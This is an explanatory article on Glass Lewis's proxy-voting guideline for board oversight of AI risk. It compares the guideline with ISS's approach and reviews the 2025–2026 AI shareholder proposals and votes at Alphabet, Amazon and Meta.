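# Glass Lewis and proxy-advisor guidance on board oversight of AI risk

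## How Glass Lewis advises shareholders and where it sits in the market

Glass Lewis (in full, Glass, Lewis & Co.) is an American proxy advisor, a firm that researches the questions on the ballot at shareholder meetings and advises institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, how to vote on them. Only one competitor, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has comparable influence. Each firm publishes standard voting guidelines, called its benchmark policy, and applies them for any client that has not chosen another policy. Since January 2025, the Glass Lewis benchmark policy for US companies has included a guideline on how boards of directors should oversee artificial intelligence, and the firm may recommend votes against directors who fail in that oversight.

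That guideline has no legal force. Whatever effect it has comes through votes that other people cast at annual meetings.

### What is on the ballot

Most large US companies hold their annual meetings in the spring, during what investors call proxy season. Some weeks beforehand, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists every item up for a vote, with the board's recommendation on each and background on the directors and their pay. Few shareholders attend in person. Instead, they send in voting instructions, and someone else (the proxy) casts their votes at the meeting.

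Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025) lists 23 votes for the June 6, 2025 shareholder meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company: ten director elections, the ratification of the auditor and twelve shareholder proposals. Alphabet's board recommended voting for all ten directors and the auditor, and against all twelve shareholder proposals.

Director elections usually have as many candidates as seats, so a vote against a director is more like a reprimand than a choice between two people. But Alphabet combines majority voting with a resignation policy, so a director who falls short of a majority must offer to resign. Under such policies, the rest of the board typically decides whether to accept.

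A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder, not the board, puts on the ballot, often asking the company to publish a report on some risk. Most are advisory, so the board may lawfully ignore them even if they pass. Glass Lewis tracks whether boards do this in its company profiles, which have an entry for failure to respond to a shareholder proposal (for Alphabet in 2025, "No").

Shareholder proposals get onto the ballot through the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14a-8, which requires a company to include a proposal if the proposal and its sponsor qualify. A sponsor needs to have held only $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. In August 2026, SEC staff stopped answering companies that ask for assurance before leaving a proposal out, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals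 Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). At the end of that month, the White House was reviewing a plan to rescind the rule, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026).

Under a dual-class structure, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others, which lets their holders control a company while owning a small part of it. Alphabet has three classes. Its 856 million Class B shares carry ten votes each, its 5.8 billion Class A shares carry one, and its 5.5 billion Class C shares carry none. Class B makes up about 7% of the shares but about 60% of the votes, so if all its holders vote no, a proposal fails even if every Class A shareholder supports it.

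### Why investors pay for advice

A fund that tracks a broad stock index owns shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, most of which hold their shareholder meetings within the same few months. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), a review of how US funds voted from 2023 to 2025, covers 6.2 million fund voting decisions at just over 500 large and mid-sized companies, or about two million a year. Votes at small companies and companies listed abroad would add to that total.

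Any one investor gains little from reading a particular proxy statement closely. A proxy advisor spreads the cost of that work across many clients by having an analyst read a filing, such as Alphabet's, once and selling them the resulting research. According to *Shareholder Votes May Become Less Predictable as Proxy Advisors Face Regulation*, in Today's General Counsel, proxy advisors became dominant by offering such cost-effective research to investors with large, diversified portfolios.

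According to Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026), a primer on the industry, concern about undue influence is greatest for investment firms with few resources, which may go beyond buying research and delegate their votes almost entirely. Critics cited in the primer call the two big advisors "unelected policymakers" on corporate governance. How many votes the advisors actually change has long been disputed.

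### From the survey to the vote

Each year, Glass Lewis surveys investors and others on governance questions before it revises its guidelines. The 2026 consultation has an unusually large subject, the four sets of research that will replace the firm's single benchmark in September 2027. Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026) reports that the firm told clients to expect a questionnaire and a consultation paper on the change from September.

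Glass Lewis publishes its revised guidelines late in the year, in time for spring shareholder meetings. They cover director elections, executive pay, changes to corporate governance and shareholder proposals. ISS follows a similar schedule and published its 2026 updates on November 25, 2025, for meetings from February 1, according to DLA Piper's *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (2025). The Glass Lewis document for 2026 runs to 90 pages. Much of it, including the guideline on AI, describes circumstances at a company that may lead to a particular recommendation. For example, Cooley's *Glass Lewis Releases Benchmark Policy Updates* describes a 2026 addition on newly listed companies whose governing documents force shareholders to take disputes to arbitration. Glass Lewis will review any such clause and may recommend a protest vote.

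An analyst then applies the guidelines to one company and writes a report, which Glass Lewis calls a Proxy Paper. The one on Alphabet came out on May 16, 2025, three weeks before the meeting. Before publication, companies in the Issuer Data Report program, which Alphabet joined, can check the key data points and correct factual errors, but they can't see the analysis or recommendations. Analysts may also talk to the people involved. The Alphabet report lists one such meeting in the preceding year, a February 2025 call with the sponsor of a shareholder proposal.

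Much of the report is reference data. It lists the largest shareholders, grades executive pay against that of similar companies (Alphabet got a D) and scores Alphabet 6.6 out of 10 on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. In 2025 the ESG profile had separate entries for board oversight of cybersecurity and of human capital. On AI it recorded only whether the company had a policy, and Alphabet did.

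A table on the first pages lists Glass Lewis's recommendations beside the board's. At Alphabet, the two differed on seven of the 23 votes. Glass Lewis opposed three of the ten directors: Larry Page over his attendance, John Doerr because the firm considered him too close to the company for a committee he sat on, and John Hennessy for several reasons, including the share structure and the board's diversity. Of the twelve shareholder proposals, three of which dealt with AI, it supported four, including one to give every share a single vote.

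Clients can depart from Glass Lewis's guidance, and the Hennessy recommendation included instructions for doing so. Since March 2025, Glass Lewis has flagged recommendations at US companies that rest partly on diversity. It tells clients who do not want to vote on that basis to support the director if they have no other concerns. In Hennessy's case, such a client would still have had to consider the share structure.

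Each client's vote depends on the policy it has chosen. Under the benchmark policy, the vote follows Glass Lewis's standard recommendation. A thematic policy is a ready-made alternative that Glass Lewis has written around a particular outlook. Mondaq gives the examples of one for investors focused on ESG and one for investors skeptical of it. With a custom policy, the client writes the rules and Glass Lewis applies them alongside its own analysis. Two clients can therefore vote in opposite ways on the same proposal at the same company, both through Viewpoint, the firm's voting software.

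When Glass Lewis (2025) announced plans to end its single benchmark policy, it said that most of its clients already used custom guidelines or a thematic policy instead. Different priorities explain at least part of this. In its first survey on stewardship, which is investors' use of votes and talks with companies to influence how those companies are run, Glass Lewis (2026) found that European investors put more emphasis on sustainability and North American investors put more on traditional governance.

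That majority is a count of clients, though, and the announcement has no breakdown by assets or votes, so how much money still follows the benchmark is unclear. The majority does matter for the AI guideline, because the guideline is part of the benchmark and an investor with a fully custom policy votes on AI oversight only if its own rules provide for it.

### Owners, past and present

Glass Lewis opened in San Francisco in 2003 and has changed hands several times since. The first buyer was Xinhua Finance, a Shanghai-based provider of financial information, which took 20% in August 2006 and agreed that December to buy the rest, for $45 million in total (China Daily, 2006). Two respected executives left in spring 2007, contending that Xinhua Finance might have withheld unfavorable information when it listed its shares in the United States, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Pension Plan Acquires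 Proxy Advisor*. The allegation was awkward for Glass Lewis because its business is judging other companies' governance.

Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a large Canadian fund, bought Glass Lewis in October 2007 for $46 million, about what Xinhua Finance had paid. The plan also subscribed to the firm's research, and Katherine Rabin, then chief executive, said Glass Lewis would remain independent. In 2013 the plan sold a 20% stake to Alberta Investment Management Corporation, another Canadian public investor, and announced the sale in *Teachers' sells 20% stake in Glass Lewis to AIMCo*.

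Both owners sold their entire stakes in March 2021 to Peloton Capital Management, a Toronto private equity firm, and Stephen Smith, a Canadian financier who chaired the firm (Glass Lewis, 2021). By then Glass Lewis was covering 30,000 meetings a year in about 100 markets. It now says it has more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds as clients.

Glass Lewis most recently merged with Clarity AI, which Rebeca Minguela founded in 2017 to sell sustainability data and AI analytics to financial institutions. Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that the companies closed the deal on September 23, 2026, and announced it the next day without disclosing financial terms. The combined company has more than 900 staff in 20 offices. In their joint announcement, Glass Lewis and Clarity AI (2026) promised a platform that connects investment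 decisions with stewardship, which investors now often handle in separate systems.

Geography is a large part of the reasoning. Glass Lewis is stronger in the United States, where proxy advisors are under political attack. Most of Clarity AI's clients are in Europe, which holds more than 80% of the world's sustainable fund assets, according to the companies. Madrid becomes the center for sustainability, data and AI work.

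### Beside ISS

ISS is older and larger than Glass Lewis. It dates from 1985 and belongs to the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse. Georgetown University counts over 3,000 ISS clients worldwide, more than twice the number Glass Lewis reports having.

Estimates of the two firms' combined market share vary. The figure cited most often in Washington comes from a House subcommittee hearing on April 29, 2025, where the firms were said to "control 97 percent of the proxy advisory market". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement* (2026) repeats that figure and attributes it to the hearing. Today's General Counsel puts their joint share at roughly 90%. The estimates probably differ because they measure different things, such as the share of clients, of revenue or of the assets behind the votes. On either figure, an investor who is unhappy with one firm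 has few alternatives besides the other.

The two benchmarks also agree on a good deal. Like Glass Lewis in the Hennessy case, ISS holds unequal voting rights against directors. Akin's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025) reports that ISS will generally recommend votes against directors at companies with such share structures, with some exceptions.

### Selling to companies as well as investors

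Investors pay Glass Lewis for candid judgments of companies, and some of those companies are also its customers. The menu on Glass Lewis' *Policy Guidelines* page lists tools for companies, including a model for equity compensation plans (which pay staff in shares), a pay-for-performance modeler and peer comparisons. Since October 2021, an affiliate, Glass Lewis Corporate, has also offered US and Canadian companies paid advice on their equity plans.

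This creates a conflict of interest. A company can pay one part of the group for help with an equity plan, and because shareholders usually have to approve such plans, another part will soon advise investors how to vote on it. Analysts might go easy on a paying customer. Even if they never do, companies might buy the service hoping they will.

In its Alphabet report, Glass Lewis describes a "strict separation" between its research analysts and the affiliate, and says the affiliate's staff had no part in preparing the report. The report does not disclose whether Alphabet had bought any advice. Institutional clients, but not other readers, can look this up in Viewpoint or ask the compliance department.

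Separating sales staff from analysts can stop a salesperson from pressuring an analyst, but it does less to address the conflict of interest that arises because both businesses earn money for the same corporate group. The assurance that the separation works also comes from Glass Lewis itself. The conflict is most direct in votes on pay, where the product and the recommendation can concern the same plan. None of the products sold to companies is specific to AI oversight, but a company that buys help with its pay plans is still a customer when Glass Lewis judges how its directors have supervised AI.

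## What the guideline asks of boards on AI, and how ISS and investors compare

Glass Lewis announced its AI guideline on November 14, 2024, for shareholder meetings held from January 1, 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *Glass Lewis 2025 U.S. Proxy Voting Policies* (2024). It covers every company that develops AI or uses it in its operations, regardless of size or industry. A bank that screens loan applications with AI is covered, as is a company that trains its own models.

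Glass Lewis expects quite a lot of these companies, but it will normally support directors even if their company ignores the guideline altogether. The exception is when poor handling of AI has already materially harmed shareholders.

### What boards should do and disclose

Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* cover AI alongside cybersecurity in a section on technology. Glass Lewis says boards should be aware of any material risks their company's AI could pose and take steps to reduce them. It also says companies should consider adopting internal AI frameworks that take ethics into account.

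Glass Lewis's firmest request is that each company disclose its board's role in overseeing AI and how it makes sure that directors understand this fast-moving subject. Glass Lewis suggests continuing education for directors, or appointing someone with AI expertise, but requires neither. It doesn't define expertise or suggest how many directors should have it.

Glass Lewis lets the full board oversee AI or assign the job to particular directors, a new committee or an existing one, such as the audit committee. It is stricter about environmental and social issues, where it wants boards to write the responsibility into committee charters or other governing documents. For AI, a clear explanation seems to be enough.

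Much of the AI guideline's wording matches the cybersecurity guideline, including the phrase "rapidly evolving and dynamic issue". Since September 2023, SEC rules have required companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity threats, and to report material incidents within days. The SEC has no equivalent rules for AI. Wenger (2026), an analyst at Glass Lewis, notes in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025 that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. Until the SEC acts on that advice, investors depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.

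### From an AI failure to a vote

Although Glass Lewis's guideline emphasizes board oversight of AI, it does not call for negative voting recommendations unless there has been a material incident, as Cooley's *Glass Lewis Updates Voting Policy Guidelines* pointed out when the guideline was new. Suppose a lender's AI system for approving loans misjudges borrowers for a year before anyone notices. During that year, Glass Lewis would generally not base a voting recommendation on the lender's oversight of AI, even if the lender's proxy statement never mentioned the subject.

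If the lender writes off the bad loans and its shares fall, Glass Lewis would need evidence that poor oversight or management of AI caused material harm to shareholders before starting a review. Losses from a recession that hurt every lender would not qualify. Poor management is enough at this stage, so the analyst doesn't need to show that the board itself was at fault.

The analyst would then review the lender's overall governance and identify the directors or committees responsible for AI risk. The review also covers how the board responded to the failure and what the company told shareholders. If the oversight, the response or the disclosure was insufficient, Glass Lewis may recommend votes against "appropriate directors". For example, a board that supervised the system reasonably well could still lose support by concealing the losses afterwards.

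The "appropriate" directors are easy to identify if the audit committee oversaw AI. They are harder to identify if the full board did, because the guideline doesn't specify whether Glass Lewis would oppose every director, only the chair, or someone else. If the board never assigned oversight, the guideline names no default director or committee to oppose. Glass Lewis has such defaults for other failures. It can oppose the audit committee for environmental and social failures when nobody has explicit responsibility, and the chair of the governance committee for missing climate disclosures.

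This gives boards an odd incentive not to assign AI oversight to a committee, since doing so identifies which directors to blame. If a board has assigned the job to nobody, an analyst could still reasonably decide that the governance chair is the appropriate director, but the guideline doesn't require it.

### What counts as material harm

Glass Lewis sets no threshold for material harm, such as a percentage fall in the share price or a minimum fine. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote or whether to trade. The AI guideline does not adopt that definition or offer another one, so the analyst has to judge each case.

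The harm also has to reach shareholders. When a company's chatbot harms users with dangerous medical advice, shareholders suffer only if lawsuits, fines or lost customers follow, and at a very large company even a serious failure may cost too little to notice. The guideline is somewhat ambiguous, because its default of making no recommendation applies "in the absence of material incidents". A chatbot scandal that did not affect the share price might be a material incident without being material harm to shareholders, and the guideline does not cover that case.

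The guideline gives Glass Lewis no grounds to oppose directors over a severe risk that has not yet caused shareholders a loss. Suppose staff at an AI developer warn that its new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, and the board never discusses the warning. Glass Lewis expects boards to reduce exposure to material risks that *could* arise, and this board has plainly failed to do so, but its shareholders have lost nothing yet.

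Glass Lewis does not wait for losses on every subject. In the 2026 guidelines, the rules on several other risks allow for action against directors over missing disclosure alone:

| Subject | What can lead to a recommendation against directors | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Material harm to shareholders from poor oversight or management | "Appropriate directors" |
| Cybersecurity | A cyberattack with a material impact, followed by a finding of poor oversight, response or disclosure | "Appropriate directors" |
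| Financial risk | Heavy exposure to risk and no disclosed board oversight | Usually the board chair, unless also chief executive |
| Environmental and social issues | No explicit disclosure of the board's role, at companies in the Russell 1000 index of large US companies | Chair of the governance committee |
| Climate | Missing or very weak disclosure, at companies with material exposure to climate risk | Chair of the committee responsible, or of the governance committee |

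One of the environmental and social rules might offer a way around the limit. It allows votes against directors when mismanagement of such risks has "threatened shareholder value", and its list of environmental and social matters is open-ended. An analyst could perhaps treat a grave AI danger as a social risk and oppose the directors before anything went wrong. But that would fit poorly with the guideline written specifically for AI, whose default is not to oppose directors in such cases.

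There are practical reasons for the lenient default. Glass Lewis uses only public information, and an analyst reading a proxy statement can't tell whether a company tests its AI systems properly. It is also much easier for a company to add a paragraph about AI to a committee's duties than to fake a large loss. The drawback of waiting is that a vote comes only at the next annual meeting after the damage, and boards have little to fear from Glass Lewis until then.

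### What investors told Glass Lewis

Glass Lewis published the results of its 2024 policy survey three days before it announced the guideline. Wenger reports that 65% of the US investors who answered wanted all companies to disclose clearly how the board oversees AI governance and ethics. In the guideline, Glass Lewis asks for much the same disclosure, but only from companies that develop or use AI.

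Respondents to the same survey agreed less on how to organize oversight. 46% thought the full board or one of its committees should be responsible for AI, and 49% wanted companies to set out the responsibility in a committee charter or similar document. Some others may have preferred to leave the arrangement to each company, as Glass Lewis does. According to Wenger's summary, most US investors favor formal oversight structures, but both figures are slightly under half.

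In the 2025 survey, 67% of US investors said they judge AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmarks or voting policies on AI. Neither answer suggests much demand for a fixed rule. Wenger also describes investors' expectations as increasing, but the figures for the two years can't establish that because they measure different things. None of the figures shows how many investors would vote against a director for failing to disclose anything about AI, which is a much stronger position than wanting the disclosure.

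### What companies disclose

In their 2025 proxy statements, 54% of S&P 100 companies (about a hundred of the largest in the US) disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Of those, 63% assigned oversight to a committee, most often audit or technology, and 37% kept it with the full board.

Glass Lewis also looked for an AI policy, which it defines as a formal policy or a clear description of the rules and ethical considerations that govern a company's use of AI. It found one at 45% of the companies. Only 28% had both a policy and disclosed board oversight. This implies that 17% had a policy but no disclosed board oversight, and about 29% had neither.

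These figures measure disclosure, so they may understate actual oversight, since a board can discuss AI at every meeting without mentioning it in the proxy statement. They may also overstate it, since a company can add "artificial intelligence" to a committee's list of duties and change nothing else. Still, 46% of the S&P 100 did not meet the guideline's most basic request in its first year. If Glass Lewis had treated AI as it treats environmental and social issues, it would generally have recommended voting against a director at each of those companies.

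ISS found far less disclosure across the wider market, where 245 of more than 3,000 companies, or about 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI. Company size probably explains most of the difference. The S&P 100 contains only very large companies, which use AI heavily and face persistent shareholder questions about it, while a group of more than 3,000 includes many small ones. The two firms may also have defined disclosure differently.

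Companies that do disclose vary widely in what they provide. Wenger compares three of them:

- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has given AI to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee. Its proxy statement had no information on directors' skills or continuing education.
- Citigroup's technology committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI, and its directors receive training that includes AI. The bank did not identify any director as an AI expert.
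- At Lockheed Martin, a defense contractor, the full board has primary responsibility and three committees handle particular parts, such as the use of AI in accounting and in classified programs. It was the only one of the three to identify directors with AI expertise.

Meta met the guideline's request to name who oversees AI but gave shareholders no way to judge what its directors know about it. Wenger suggests that some would find this disclosure insufficient for a company that uses AI so widely. But under the guideline, that is not a reason to vote against any director.

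Wenger also notes that Lockheed, unlike Meta, had no shareholder proposals on AI in 2025, and takes this as a possible sign that good disclosure heads off shareholders' concerns. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Lockheed sells mainly to governments, while Meta runs services that billions of people use, including children, and would attract campaigners however well it described its committees.

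### Alphabet's directors in 2025

Alphabet, one of the world's leading AI developers, held its June 2025 meeting in the first proxy season under the guideline. Glass Lewis opposed Larry Page, John Doerr and John Hennessy, but none of the reasons it listed concerned AI.

Page had attended fewer than 75% of his board and committee meetings. Doerr sat on the compensation committee while his venture capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, was investing in some of the same companies as Alphabet's venture arm. Hennessy was accountable for the share structure and the board's diversity because he chaired the nominating and governance committee. Women made up 20% of the board, below the 30% minimum Glass Lewis looks for.

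Analysts can easily apply most of these tests from public documents, for example by looking up an attendance record or counting the women on a board. No comparable figure exists for how well a board supervises AI. The report's table of directors' skills had columns for cybersecurity and technology but none for AI. Alphabet disclosed its directors' skills only in aggregate, so shareholders could not use a company matrix to see which directors knew about AI.

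The report also shows that Glass Lewis can be cautious about opposing directors over legal trouble. US courts had ruled in August 2024 that Google broke antitrust law in online search, and in April 2025 that it did so in advertising technology. Glass Lewis warned that it might oppose directors if such cases implicated the board or management, but decided not to do so yet because the investigations were ongoing. In 2024, Alphabet had also paid $3.0 billion, less than 1% of that year's revenue, over a European antitrust fine after losing its final appeal.

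None of this tested the AI guideline. But companies can spend years appealing a ruling, and if Glass Lewis takes the same approach to AI lawsuits, the directors who were in charge at the time may have left the board before the appeals end.

Glass Lewis also uses discretion when it finds fault. It criticized the nominating and governance committee for failing to act on a 2024 proposal to end the unequal share classes. About 70% of the votes cast would have supported the proposal if the insiders' shares had carried one vote each. Glass Lewis still recommended voting for Frances Arnold, who had served on that committee with Hennessy. Opposition would have been symbolic, because Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held about 52% of the votes and could elect every nominee by themselves.

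### ISS and the later editions

ISS's 2026 US benchmark policy has no separate rule on board oversight of AI. ISS relies on a general rule that allows it, in extraordinary circumstances, to recommend votes against directors for material failures of governance, stewardship or risk oversight.

This rule is broader than the Glass Lewis guideline in that it does not depend on a loss to shareholders. In principle, ISS could act earlier and oppose the board of the imaginary AI developer that ignored its staff's warning. However, the rule applies only in "extraordinary circumstances", which is a high bar. It also does not tell boards what ISS would like them to disclose about AI, so the Glass Lewis guideline gives them clearer advice.

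Before the 2026 season, ISS surveyed investors and others on whether companies should use a global framework to manage AI risk, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) principles or the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season*, 58% of investors thought the time was right, while 84% of the other respondents thought it was too soon. Those other respondents typically include many companies and their advisers, who would have to apply the framework.

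ISS did not go on to adopt an AI rule in its 2026 policy updates. *ISS Announces Benchmark Policy Updates for the 2026 Proxy Season* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025) summarizes those updates, which concern executive and director pay, unequal voting rights and certain shareholder proposals.

Glass Lewis also left AI oversight off its list of changes for 2026. Bell, Gartland and Grasso (2026), in *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, report that the main revisions concerned mandatory arbitration and the method for comparing pay with performance. The test for opposing directors over AI stayed the same in substance. JD Supra's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025* quotes the first edition as allowing opposition where the board's "oversight, response, or disclosure" is insufficient, and the 2026 edition keeps those three grounds. One difference is that the 2026 edition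 presents its opinions as those of the benchmark policy.

For the 2027 season, Glass Lewis planned to publish a new edition of its benchmark in early October 2026, with limited revisions to reflect that year's main regulatory and governance developments, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming "Multi-Perspective Research" Framework*. The benchmark will still apply throughout that season. *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order* (Duman, 2026) reports that ISS's changes for 2027 take effect on February 1.

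## How Glass Lewis judges shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders who worry about a company's AI can file a proposal before anything goes wrong. Glass Lewis judges these proposals under a different test from the one for directors, and it can support them even if shareholders haven't lost money. In 2025, the firm supported two of the three AI proposals at Alphabet. Investors have been less receptive, with average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta falling from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026.

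### The test for AI proposals

The test first appeared in Glass Lewis' *2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, in the volume on shareholder proposals. Glass Lewis believes directors and managers should normally make policy decisions, including those on social and political issues, because they almost always know more than shareholders about the company's strategy and risks. It makes an exception when a proposal is clearly linked to raising the company's value or reducing its risks, and the company has handled the issue inadequately.

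Glass Lewis decides on AI proposals case by case. Its analysts consider:

- what the proposal would have the company do
- what the company and its peers disclose about their use of AI and its oversight
- lawsuits, fines and high-profile controversies over the company's use of AI
- any other sign that the company's handling of AI is a clear risk to shareholder value

Glass Lewis doesn't explain how much weight it gives each factor or what it does when they conflict. It has default positions on some other subjects. For example, it generally supports requests for more reporting on climate risk and generally opposes proposals to give shareholders a vote on climate strategy, because it considers strategy the board's job. It has no default position on AI, so its recommendation depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

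A pending lawsuit can count in a proposal's favor even if the share price never moved. A lower standard for supporting a proposal than for opposing a director seems reasonable, because an advisory request for a report is a much milder step.

### Proposal 10: political and religious bias

Inspire Investing, an asset manager that follows "biblically responsible" principles, filed proposal 10 for Alphabet's June 2025 meeting on behalf of a shareholder. Inspire wanted the board to report on how it oversees the risk that generative AI is biased against religious or political views, and on whether such bias could affect people's civil rights. Inspire argued that vague policies on misinformation and hate speech lead AI models to censor views on subjects such as COVID-19 and abortion, and that this creates legal risk.

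Alphabet's board replied that the company builds AI for users of all viewpoints and already publishes a good deal about how it does so. It cited its AI principles, an annual report on responsible AI, and its model cards, which describe a model's training, testing and limitations.

Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal. It thought the assessment would probably take a lot of resources and might add little to Alphabet's existing disclosures. It also thought Inspire had not made a compelling case that the board had failed in its oversight or that Alphabet had discriminated against any religious or political view.

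However, the analyst noted that the duties of Alphabet's board committees did not appear to explicitly mention how the board oversees AI. The analyst relied instead on the previous year's proxy statement, which said that the full board regularly discussed AI and received updates from the audit committee. Proposal 10 was therefore the closest of the three to what Glass Lewis wants from boards, although Inspire's request covered only one kind of AI risk.

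### Proposal 11: the data used to train AI

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that campaigns against what it calls "woke" executives, filed proposal 11 with Alphabet. The proposal requested a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI, what Alphabet does about those risks, and how it measures success.

In its speech at the meeting, NLPC (2025) argued that people who use Google Search and YouTube don't realize they are supplying material for commercial AI. It warned that private emails or business documents could resurface in unexpected ways and lead to lawsuits and fines. It also argued that the report would cost little.

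Alphabet's board answered that Google keeps an auditable record of all its AI models and applications, including where their data came from and how Google used it. Website publishers can opt out of having their content used for AI training, and the company has separate protections for private data.

Glass Lewis found Alphabet's disclosures about as good as Amazon's and Meta's but still supported the proposal. It reasoned that Alphabet was developing AI quickly, and that more disclosure could help shareholders judge the risks and reassure customers about their privacy. It cited Apple's $95 million settlement of claims that its Siri assistant had recorded private conversations, and a similar lawsuit pending against Google.

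Those two cases are about eavesdropping more than AI training. The analyst had also described a lawsuit by artists who accuse Google of training its image generator on copyrighted pictures without permission. That case fits the proposal better, but the recommendation doesn't mention it.

### Proposal 12: AI-driven advertising

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian nonprofit, submitted Proposal 12 on behalf of the United Church of Canada Pension Plan, calling for an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights. The sponsors pointed out that advertising brings in more than 75% of Alphabet's revenue. They argued that ad-targeting algorithms can worsen discrimination, and that Alphabet had not explained how it checked dozens of new ad products for such harm.

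The board said its human rights program already advises product teams and consults outside experts. Google also bans advertisers from targeting people by sensitive categories and publishes a yearly report on ad safety.

Glass Lewis agreed that Alphabet had done quite a lot. Google had blocked or removed 5.1 billion bad ads in 2024, and a law firm had audited its civil rights record in 2023. But the audit addressed targeted advertising only briefly, and regulators in several countries were investigating Google's advertising business. Glass Lewis considered the issue a material risk and supported the proposal.

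### Are the recommendations consistent?

Conservative groups filed proposals 10 and 11. Glass Lewis opposed one and supported the other, so the sponsors' politics don't explain the results. The analyst noted that some of NLPC's past proposals looked like ordinary environmental or social requests but seemed designed to hold companies back, yet Glass Lewis still judged this NLPC proposal on the information it would give shareholders.

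The reasons Glass Lewis gave for opposing proposal 10 don't explain the results very well either. One was cost, but the independent assessment in proposal 12 would probably cost more than a report by the board. Another was that Alphabet already disclosed enough, but Glass Lewis also found Alphabet's disclosure substantial on advertising and as good as its peers' on training data.

The clearest difference is the evidence of legal trouble. Google faced lawsuits over privacy and copyright, and investigations into its advertising. The analyst found no comparable record on political and religious bias. A critic could reply that the analyst's list of AI controversies at Alphabet left out the one Inspire had raised, the botched launch of Gemini's image generator. Much of the advertising trouble also concerned competition rather than human rights.

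The size of the business at risk may matter too. At the same meeting, Glass Lewis opposed proposal 9, which asked for an outside report on Alphabet's work in conflict zones, despite press reports that Google employees had given Israel's military access to the company's latest AI. Glass Lewis considered Alphabet's human rights disclosures adequate for that work, though it found much the same program inadequate for advertising. But advertising brought in most of Alphabet's $350 billion in revenue in 2024, while Google expected its cloud contract with Israel to bring in about $1.26 billion over seven years.

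The recommendations are therefore defensible, but a sponsor would have struggled to predict them from the published test. A sponsor who wants Glass Lewis's support should probably focus less on gaps in a company's disclosure and more on lawsuits and fines in a large part of its business.

### How shareholders voted

Proposal 11 won 12.4% of the vote in 2025. When NLPC tried again in 2026, the proposal won 12.3%, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). At Meta, support for the same request rose from 9.9% to 10.2%.

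Those percentages understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders of both companies control most of the votes. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, they held 52.9%, leaving 47.1% for everyone else. If all shares voted and the founders opposed the proposal, the 12.3% in favor came entirely from that 47.1%:

0.123 ÷ 0.471 ≈ 0.26

So about 26% of the other votes supported the proposal. The same calculation for Meta, where founders held 60.8% of the votes, also gives about 26% (0.102 ÷ 0.392).

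The founders very probably voted no, as both boards usually oppose such proposals. The estimates in the table below assume full turnout, which is less realistic, so they are more likely to be too low than too high. If holders of only 80% of the other votes at Alphabet took part, support among them would have been about 30%.

| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Votes in favor | Estimated support outside the founders |
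|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data sourcing | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on AI data sourcing | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on data centers and climate goals | Amazon | 18.4% | No adjustment |
| Report on data centers and climate goals | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on data centers and climate goals | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

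Excluding the founders' votes changes the ranking. Amazon's climate proposal got 18.4%, the highest result for any AI proposal at the three companies in 2026 and more than twice what similar proposals got at Alphabet and Meta. But Amazon has no founder with a majority of the votes. With the founders' votes excluded, support for the climate report was similar at all three companies, and support for the data-sourcing report was higher.

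Even so, most outside investors rejected it. The founders held about the same share of Alphabet's votes in 2025, so roughly three-quarters of the other votes went against Glass Lewis's recommendation on proposal 11. The same investors will oppose a board when they see a strong enough reason. In 2026, for example, about two-thirds of the outside votes at Alphabet and Meta, by the same calculation, supported giving every share one vote.

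NLPC's request got less support at Amazon, where it won 10.8% of the vote in 2025, according to PRI, an investor network that tracks such votes. Google and Meta have had more public fights over personal data, which may explain some of the difference.

### The 0.001% vote at Amazon

Glass Lewis reports that 0.001% of votes at Amazon's 2026 meeting supported an AI advisory council made up largely of workers. It treats this result and the 3.7% support at Alphabet as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards on how to govern AI.

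The Amazon figure is poor evidence for that, because the proposal for an AI advisory council seems not to have been one of the four shareholder proposals listed in Amazon's *Proxy Overview* (2026). Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* reports that a warehouse worker, Joan Morris, presented it from the floor of the meeting, and United for Respect titled its text *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution* (2026).

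Nearly all shareholders vote in advance, using a form that lists only the items the company has included, so they would have had no chance to support a floor proposal. The 0.001% probably reflects the few shares whose owners voted at the meeting, and it can't show what Amazon's investors think of a workers' council.

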